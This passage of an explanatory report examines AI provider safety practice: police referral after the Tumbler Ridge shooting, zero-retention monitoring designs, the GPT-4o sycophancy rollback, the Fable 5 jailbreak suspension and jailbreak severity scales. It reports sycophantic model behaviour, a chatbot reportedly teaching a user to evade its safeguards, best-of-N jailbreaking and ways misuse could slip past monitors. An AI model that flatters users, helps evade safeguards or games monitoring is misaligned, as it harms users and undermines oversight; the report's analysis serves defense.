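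- Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.
- Canadian police get a direct contact at the company.
- OpenAI will improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. She said the changes took effect "several months" before the letter, but OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the exact date. If the new criteria were in place before the attack, a review of recent bans under them might have brought the case to the police in time.

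In September the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Several victims and their families have also sued. That same month, an American journalist who had obtained some of the conversations reported that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026). If so, the refusals and filters failed before OpenAI had to decide whether to call the police.

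British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating too. In February, the office asked OpenAI for its policies and for details of the attacker's interactions with its products. OpenAI didn't comply, and in September the office ordered it to produce the documents. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a court to review the order. Until the court rules, outsiders must rely mainly on OpenAI's description of what its reviewers saw.

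Canada's federal government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, in June. It would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). It would not require them to report violent content to the police, although British Columbia had asked for that. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said a federal minister had told her that guidelines would cover reporting, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

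### How early to call the police

Michael Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* against a law that lowers the threshold for reporting users to the police. He accepts that in hindsight a report would have been better than a ban alone. But he expects that a legal duty to report would push companies to watch their users more closely, and that low standards would expose people to needless police investigations. He adds that the same reasoning would presumably apply to email, text messages and documents stored online, and so to nearly everything people write.

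The number of false leads depends on whom the provider reports. Suppose it bans 10,000 people a year for violent content, and five of them will go on to attack someone. If it reports them all, the police get 9,995 false leads. At four hours each, checking these takes about 40,000 hours, or a year's work for 20 officers. The police could probably manage this, but thousands of novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress would have to explain their private conversations to them. Suppose instead that trained reviewers choose 200 cases to report, including three of the five attackers. The false leads fall to 197, but the provider doesn't report the other two attackers.

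Geist's concern about surveillance applies less to Tumbler Ridge than to a general duty to report users. OpenAI had already scanned the conversations, and its staff had read enough to ban the user. With a lower threshold for referral, OpenAI could have referred the case without further monitoring. Its more flexible criteria seem justified for cases like this, in which people have reviewed the account and banned it for violence.

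A legal duty to report is harder to justify. A company penalized for every attacker it misses, but not for false alarms, will report almost anything. It would also be passing private conversations to the state on the state's orders. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the rights the bill already engages, and a reporting duty would make that concern more serious.

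Geist would instead make companies publish their standards for contacting the police and the number of disclosures they make each year. If the standards turned out to be too strict, the government could set uniform ones. The totals would be more useful if companies also published how many reports the police found groundless.

OpenAI's old cases could provide some of this evidence. After speaking with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the company would review accounts it had already flagged and report any that met the new criteria. In BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, a spokesperson confirmed the conversation but not that promise.

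## Keeping records for safety without exposing customers' data

Investigations, appeals and reports to the police all require a record of the conversation. Many businesses want the provider to keep no records, and some have legal duties that make it difficult to let the provider keep any. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to satisfy these customers by leaving the records under the customer's control and allowing only software to read them.

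### What monitoring has to store

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of misuse that only a longer record would reveal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation on its own could be ordinary research.

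If a provider keeps only its classifiers' scores and deletes the text, it may be unable to tell misuse from legitimate use. Suppose 300 requests about pesticides arrive from one education app in an evening, and each gets a middling score. They could come from chemistry students, or from one person using best-of-N jailbreaking, which means rewording a forbidden request hundreds of times in the hope that a version gets through. The scores alone would not be enough to tell which, but the text probably would.

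Regulated businesses gave Anthropic two reasons for objecting to its keeping the text. First, a bank that lets another company store its clients' data has to notify those clients, amend contracts and audit the new arrangement. Second, rules restrict who may read privileged legal papers, non-public financial information and reports on drug safety. The businesses' own staff have the training and clearance to read such material, but Anthropic's reviewers are outsiders.

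Storage by the provider does not always break privacy rules, although CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes it as a violation of privacy frameworks and of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. OpenAI, for example, lets customers with a suitable healthcare contract send it patient data under some arrangements in which it keeps the data. For many firms, the obstacle is probably the cost and risk of compliance rather than an outright ban.

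### Default retention, modified monitoring and ZDR

OpenAI offers API customers several arrangements. All but the default need its approval or apply at its decision.

| Arrangement | What happens to prompts and responses |
|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI keeps them in abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | OpenAI leaves them out of these logs, but features that save conversations still work |
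| Zero data retention (ZDR) | OpenAI leaves them out of these logs and also stops its main text services from saving conversations |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | They stay in storage that the customer controls, where OpenAI's software checks them |
| Private Retention | OpenAI keeps encrypted copies on its own servers for software to check, and staff don't read them unless the law requires it |
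| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and staff may read it |

Suppose the gardening app asks OpenAI to save a conversation so that the user can continue it the next day. OpenAI saves it under Modified Abuse Monitoring but ignores the request under ZDR, so a gardening company with ZDR has to store the conversation itself. Customers with either arrangement also become responsible for their users' compliance with OpenAI's policies and for any legally required moderation and reporting.

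Some data can remain on the provider's machines even under zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI may hold encrypted data from a prompt in a cache for up to 24 hours, and it stores responses to background tasks for about ten minutes. Some features, including file uploads and batches of non-urgent requests, are not eligible for ZDR, so a company that buys it still has to check which features its developers use.

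Suspected child abuse images are an exception to every data retention arrangement, including zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI scans uploaded images and files, and if its classifier flags an image, it keeps the image for a person to review. If a clinic uploads a photograph of a child's rash and the classifier flags it by mistake, an OpenAI employee could therefore look at it.

Under Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms, if its classifiers flag a chat as a violation, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic may keep data if the law requires it or to deal with violations of its usage policy, and it can hold flagged sessions for up to two years.

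### From the June rule to the December deadline

On June 9, 2026, the day it launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its strongest models, which it calls Covered Models. The rule applied even to customers with existing ZDR arrangements. A company that wanted Fable 5 had to turn on retention in at least part of its account, though it could keep ZDR for older models in the rest.

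Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after software flags it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

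Anthropic withdrew both models three days after the launch because of the US export controls. InfoQ reported that Amazon Bedrock customers who had turned on data sharing for their whole account then had to restore the old setting themselves.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under the new rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, also declined because it did not want to expose its private questions. Anthropic had expected resistance, writing in an August risk report quoted by Axios that the rule would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

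OpenAI did not adopt a rule like Anthropic's. On August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR on its most capable models. Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic planned to soften its rule, and on September 1 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

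EFS can't be only a reply to OpenAI, though the timing makes it look like one. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group that represents large US banks had spent months on the design. Competition may have hastened the announcement, or led Anthropic to bring back ZDR before the replacement was ready.

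By December both systems were available to at least some customers. Kovacs (2026) reported on November 24, in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, that EFS had entered public beta. EFS works through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, but not yet through Microsoft Foundry. OpenAI's documentation lists ZDR with PSP among its data controls and points customers to a setup guide. It also cites an appendix of the technical paper that OpenAI had promised for September, so the paper has appeared.

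Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the temporary ZDR to Fable 5.2 but limits it to customers' internal business applications, except for certain products with their own agreements. Anthropic can change or withdraw it at any time. On Bedrock, eligible customers keep ZDR through December 31, 2026. After that, AWS will retain all their traffic to these models for up to 30 days so that software can check it for abuse. A bank that wants this data in its own storage has little time to set that up and depends on Amazon having the option ready.

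### How the two systems work

Suppose a bank uses Claude with all of the EFS options turned on:

1. An employee sends a request. Anthropic's live classifiers check it as usual, and Claude answers.
2. The request and answer go into the bank's own cloud storage, encrypted with the bank's key. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
3. Monitoring software reads a rolling window of the bank's traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the bank's credentials. It can also notice an AI agent going beyond its instructions, such as by exploiting a flaw to get into a database.
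4. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team collects it from storage or through an API.
5. The team finds the underlying conversations in the bank's records and decides what to do.

On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring and keeps the data in its own environment. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that even the cloud companies' staff can't read the conversations.

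Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. People outside a company might therefore still read its flagged conversations if it moved its logs but did not choose automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

PSP works in much the same way, though OpenAI has been clearer about what its staff learn. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes both versions, one that stores content on the customer's infrastructure and one that stores encrypted content on OpenAI's.

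| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's storage, or OpenAI's servers |
| Who controls the keys | Customer, if it chooses this option | Customer |
| Who reads the content | Software run by Anthropic or the cloud company | Software run by OpenAI |
| What the customer receives | Safety Case | Full alert |
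| What the provider's staff receive | Anthropic's announcement mentions only flags to the customer | Category and severity of the alert |
| Who investigates | Customer | Customer, while OpenAI decides whether to act against the account |
| How to appeal | Anthropic's announcement describes no special process | Customer can choose to send OpenAI the relevant content |

A customer may have to give up some privacy to appeal a restriction. Suppose OpenAI's staff see a severe alert about hacking and restrict the bank's account. The bank checks its records and finds that its own security team was running an authorized break-in test. It can explain this to OpenAI, but proving it may require handing over transcripts that describe the bank's security weaknesses.

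Mistakes are also harder for the provider to find if only customers can read flagged conversations. Its own reviewers can't see that a detector keeps flagging, say, fraud prevention as fraud. The provider depends on customers to report false alarms, and a customer's busy security team may simply close the case.

### Software that reads what staff cannot

Both companies emphasize that their employees can't see the content, but their software has to decrypt the text to analyze it. A customer has to trust that the software sends out only what the provider has promised, and that nobody at the provider can change it to send more.

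Confidential computing can reduce customers' need to trust the provider. The monitoring program runs in a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator can't read. In a step called remote attestation, the processor produces a signed statement identifying exactly which program it is running. The customer's system checks this statement against a version the customer has approved and releases the decryption key only if they match. If an engineer had altered the program to copy out prompts, the statement would not match and the customer's system would withhold the key.

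In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that works on private infrastructure, recommends tools of this kind for safety monitoring. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are awkward because a new version of the program doesn't match the one the customer approved. If the provider has to respond to a new attack within hours, customers must either all approve the change quickly or all trust the provider to approve it for them.

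Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers designs like PSP entirely feasible but thinks verifying them is the difficult part. He told CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that security products have worked from derived signals for a generation. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that neither company had published an independent audit of its design as of early September. Customers can check where their files are and who has opened them, but without an audit they have to take much of the software's behavior on trust.

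OpenAI's terms are another reason for caution, because they leave unclear whether OpenAI can read content stored under Private Retention. In its August preview, OpenAI said customers would control the keys to content on its servers and its staff would have no copies of those keys. Its current terms for Private Retention exclude the content from human review "unless required by applicable law". That exception may mean only that OpenAI would ask the customer for the key, or it may mean that OpenAI has some way to read the text.

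### When the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer works well if one employee is misusing the model. The customer's security team can look up who was logged in, interview the person and revoke their access. It also knows far more than the provider could about whether the work was legitimate.

Having customers keep their own records also suits many thefts of credentials, since the customer is the victim. Suppose a thief uses a hospital's key at 3 a.m. to write malicious software. The hospital can see from its records that no employee was working on anything similar, and cancel the key. But a thief who also controls the hospital's cloud account might delete the logs or the Safety Case, so the hospital should keep these where an ordinary administrator can't erase them.

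The arrangement is weakest when the customer is dishonest. An alert would warn the customer that its project had been flagged, and it could then ignore the alert, change its methods or destroy the records. PSP gives OpenAI some protection against this, because OpenAI's staff still learn the alert's category and severity and can act on them. Anthropic says its enforcement systems continue to apply under the temporary ZDR, but its EFS announcement doesn't explain what information those systems would have about a case the customer had concealed.

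OpenAI can also move a customer to Safety Retention when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff can then read whatever the classifiers flag. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, which gives a customer who is misusing the model time to stop or move to another provider. OpenAI also reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, so its promise of ZDR is less absolute than its August post suggested.

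Providers therefore guard against dishonest companies mainly by deciding who qualifies for ZDR. Large banks are unlikely to run a weapons project through Claude, but other companies can get ZDR through intermediaries. Anthropic lets the makers of certain products built on Claude offer it to their own business customers, under terms agreed with each maker. The biologists who hid their chikungunya research from Anthropic did so partly by using a ZDR service, so a provider has good reason to ask who is behind each intermediary.

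An attack spread over several customers is harder to detect if the software examines each customer's storage separately. Suppose a thief steals keys from a bank, a retailer and a university, and sends a third of a hacking project through each. The software would find only a fragment in each customer's storage. OpenAI's staff might notice three weak alerts in the same category on the same day, but they couldn't compare the text to see whether the alerts were related. Neither company's announcement explains whether its software can link content from different customers, and many customers would object to such linking.

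### Analysis of aggregate use

A provider can answer some safety questions without anyone reading individual conversations. These include what people use a new model for and whether a kind of request is becoming more common. Anthropic described a system for this, Clio, in December 2024. In Clio, Claude summarizes each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude describes each group. Clio then drops groups that come from too few people and checks the remaining descriptions for private information before staff see them.

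Clio is useful for detecting abuse spread across many conversations. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts that were generating spam to manipulate search engines, even though no single conversation had broken the rules.

Clio is much less useful against rare and serious misuse, because the minimum group size that protects privacy also hides small groups. Suppose 4,000 people ask about tomato blight, three ask how to spread a crop disease across a region, and the minimum is 100 people. Staff would see only the group asking about tomato blight. A provider could lower the minimum for dangerous subjects, but a description of three people's conversations might be enough to identify them. Clio also works from conversations that Anthropic has stored, so it doesn't help with customers who want nothing stored.

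### The New York Times order

A provider may not be able to control what happens to the records it keeps. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased themselves. The order came in a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* and had nothing to do with misuse or safety. As a result, a conversation about a user's illness could remain in OpenAI's records after the user had deleted it.

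OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers, because it had never kept their data. This shows the practical advantage of ZDR over a promise to delete data after 30 days, which a court can override by ordering the company to preserve data it still holds.

EFS and the customer-storage version of PSP provide less protection than this. When the bank in the earlier example had ZDR, it could choose to keep no record of its employees' conversations. Under EFS, it has a full record in its own storage. If a client sues the bank, the client's lawyers could ask for that record, and the bank might have to preserve it for years. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that neither company has addressed whether someone suing it could obtain logs that its customers hold.

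### Weighing retention against ZDR

Retaining conversations helps providers detect attacks split across several conversations. Brown and colleagues found that a monitor limited to one conversation at a time misses most of these attacks. Stored text also lets a provider that learns of a new technique search for earlier victims, as well as block future attempts.

Software that reads the customer's storage can do both of these things. If the provider keeps the records, investigators who have seen many attacks can also examine them and compare one customer's traffic with another's. This helps especially against thieves with keys from several companies. A small business with no security team also gains little from receiving a Safety Case that nobody there knows how to investigate.

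ZDR's advantage is that the provider keeps no text for anyone to steal, misread or demand. This protection also doesn't depend on the provider leaving its policies unchanged. Anthropic changed its retention rule for customers with existing ZDR arrangements and partly reversed the change within three months, which gives a cautious hospital reason to prefer a technical limit to a promise. If retention makes careful companies stay with older models or switch to a competitor, the provider loses their business without making them any safer.

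Letting large companies with capable security teams hold the records themselves seems a reasonable compromise, because these companies are easy to identify and have their own reasons to investigate a stolen key. The provider should probably hold the records for new or little-known customers, because it has less reason to trust them to act on an alert.

Anthropic already has some evidence that could test this. From June it was able to monitor traffic to Fable 5 from organizations that had used ZDR, though many of them did not switch to the model and it was unavailable for part of that time. Anthropic could publish how many cases of misuse it found among those that switched, and how many its live filters had missed. If there were almost none, the June rule was hard to justify for such customers.

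A controlled test would be more informative. Outside testers could run the same divided attacks under ZDR, under EFS or PSP, and under full retention with human investigators. Some attacks should use one company's account and others the accounts of several companies. The testers could compare how many attacks each system caught, how long it took and how many innocent customers it flagged. If EFS or PSP did nearly as well as full retention, providers would have little reason to hold the content themselves. If they missed most of the attacks that used several companies' accounts, customers would have to decide whether to let the provider's software compare their conversations with those of other companies.

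## Patching, rolling back and suspending a live model

An alert or a ban deals with one customer. If the model itself misbehaves, or a jailbreak works for anyone who learns it, the provider has to change the service for everyone, including customers who were using the model without any trouble.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early systematic account of the options, sorts them into five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its abilities, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. Providers can combine these measures. If someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, for instance, the provider could keep it running for a few safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation.

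The table lists the main options from mildest to most drastic. The times for prompt changes, new classifiers, rollbacks and suspensions are based on the two cases described below, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Measure | Speed | Side effects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Hours | May alter unrelated answers | Restore the old prompt |
| Add or tighten a filter | Hours for a new threshold, days or weeks for a new classifier | More false positives | Loosen or remove the filter |
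| Switch off a feature | Minutes to hours | Breaks products that use the feature | Switch it back on |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day | Loses the update's improvements | Release a repaired update |
| Restrict the model to some users | Hours if the provider already knows whom to trust, otherwise weeks | Harmless users lose access | Readmit users in stages |
| Suspend the model | Hours | Stops every product that has no substitute | Quick technically, but a government may have to agree |

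A provider can stop a model from browsing the web while ordinary chat continues, or limit its image tools, as xAI did with Grok. More drastic measures can be faster than milder ones. Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline within five hours of a government order, while OpenAI needed about a day to replace one version of GPT-4o with another.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containing an incident from fixing its cause. Closing the account of a user who is designing a pathogen with the model contains the incident, unless the user has already shared the design. Training the model to refuse such requests fixes the cause, but it takes longer and needs testing. A provider can therefore contain the incident first while it works on the fix.

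The provider also has to decide in advance who may act. In one of the paper's scenarios, a model begins hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. Software cuts off most customers once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. A few hours later, the head of the security team shuts the model down without waking the chief executive. Automatic cutoffs save time in a real emergency, but a false alarm could stop thousands of products from working.

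### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

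| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before release | Automated tests look good and trial users like the update, but some expert testers feel that something is slightly off |
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins the release and completes it the next day |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins the rollback |
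| Tuesday, April 29 | Free users are back on the old version, and paying users are due to follow that day |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes a detailed explanation |

The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

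Suppose one answer points out a flaw in a user's business plan and another praises the plan. The main signal scores them 0.8 and 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the critical answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60.

The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this problem, because it also measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he was concerned that the company had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. The testers' unease was the only warning, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable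 numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The prompt change was a useful stopgap, and OpenAI says it reduced much of the harm. But a prompt only adds instructions to a model whose training still favors flattery, so OpenAI also restored the earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back before paying users.

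The rollback worked because OpenAI still had an earlier version that behaved better. Rolling back would not have helped if the earlier version had the same flaw, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider may sometimes have to withdraw several versions at once.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised that problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability could block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, which address the gap directly. It planned to try some updates on volunteers first and promised to announce even subtle changes. Outsiders rarely hear about testers' doubts, so they will find it harder to check whether OpenAI now listens to them.

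### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

OpenAI itself chose to roll back GPT-4o. With Claude Fable 5, the US government forced the decision after Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported a jailbreak.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs how the report reached the government. Amazon's researchers had been testing Fable 5 since its release and told Anthropic what they found. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading company's models worried him. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

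| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control order |
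| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for everyone |
| June 16 | Talks in Washington have ended without a deal |
| June 26 | The government lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

The order barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. It didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

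The participants disagree about what happened before the order. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on June 12 trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The source at Anthropic described a sudden call at 1 p.m. with no details of the threat. Amazon, which has said the least, told reporters through a spokesperson that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

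The jailbreak may not have been the only cause. Relations had already worsened over the Pentagon contract, though Sacks denied any connection. *The Washington Post*, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that Anthropic had given about 50 more organizations access to Mythos than the 111 the government had approved. It also reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

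The public evidence about the danger mostly supports Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the model had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But all eight other models Anthropic tested on that flaw, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report through Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender might ask.

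The government's reasoning is harder to assess. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order when issuing it, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics about the threat. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no company knows how to build.

Anthropic eventually fixed the problem with the new classifier, which blocked nearly all uses of Amazon's technique but also blocked harmless programming more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier may have done more to settle the dispute than to make Fable 5 safer.

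Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, to a limited group. The government could approve Mythos 5 users by name, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone.

A pause of a day or two would have been reasonable while experts checked Amazon's report, because the model behind Fable 5 has exceptional hacking abilities. Eighteen days is much harder to justify for something that weaker models could do. A milder correction would have been for Anthropic to send all security questions to Claude Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. The order did not allow this, because it restricted people by nationality, whatever they asked.

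Anthropic might have avoided the order by offering such a measure itself. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Other officials might have wanted the controls anyway, but temporarily switching off one kind of help would have harmed Anthropic far less than losing the whole model.

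### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no common measure of how bad the jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale to provide one. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria.

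| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could do the same with tools they already have | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
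| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores sets the level, except that a jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0 however easy or widespread it is. Reviewers can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if the provider has no quick fix, or if the model has revealed a single flaw so serious that it needs its own response.

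Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's technique would probably also rate CJS-0 under this rule, if Anthropic's tests of other models are right. Measuring the gain against existing tools makes sense, because blocking one model does little when attackers can easily use another. But if five companies' models share a weakness, each company can use the other four as an excuse to rate the jailbreak of its own model at zero, and none has to fix the weakness.

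A scale also doesn't settle who does the scoring. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that, in his experience, the companies listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. Anthropic has promised to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them, and to have a team watch for reports around the clock. Its June announcement set no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks.

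The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, recommends giving the US government a larger role through a standing process for collecting reports of jailbreaks, assessing their severity and responding in proportion. CAISI and the National Security Agency would also meet AI companies every month. Such a process could have given officials an option between doing nothing and banning the model in June.

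The idea of a shared scale has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. On November 10, Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up in 2023. The proposed scale resembles CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws, and grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

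### What slows a correction

Many API customers use a snapshot, a fixed and dated version of a model, so that its behavior doesn't change without warning. Suppose the gardening company tested its app on a snapshot from March, and the provider trains a safer version in June. The app will keep using the March version until the company switches or the provider forces it to. Forcing the switch moves the app to the safer version but takes away the stability the company wanted.

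A filter avoids much of this problem, because the provider can put the same one in front of every snapshot. Probes are an exception, since each model needs its own. Snapshots can also protect customers from a bad update, because a company that uses an older snapshot won't receive it.

Copies on other companies' servers cause further delay. When Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, Anthropic could promise only to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. A similar delay in patching a model would be more serious, because attackers could move to whichever cloud still ran the old safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers require any partner that holds a model's weights to carry out corrections when asked.

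Withdrawing a model becomes harder as more people depend on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had time to be built into many other products. Fable 5 also lasted only three days, but Anthropic described it as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

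A sudden shutdown can do serious harm if, say, a mental health service or an emergency service relies on the model. It can also send customers to a competitor that is less careful, so a provider may wait too long before acting. The paper suggests several ways to reduce these costs:

- Contracts should allow the provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and make exceptions to any guarantee of uptime. Otherwise the provider might come under pressure to restore a dangerous model.
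- Customers in critical fields should have a substitute ready, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The provider should contact these customers first.
- Providers could pool the cost of withdrawals in a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do for large losses.

Substitute models need testing before an emergency. If the gardening app sends long documents and the substitute accepts only short ones, the app's requests will fail even though a model is available.

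A hurried repair can break something else, which is partly why OpenAI spread its rollback over a day. But the more a provider tests a repair, the longer the original weakness remains, unless the provider blocks it in the meantime with a temporary filter or by disabling a feature.

### Who can order a withdrawal

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the US Commerce Department based its order against Anthropic on a 2018 export control law and a rule about technology that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

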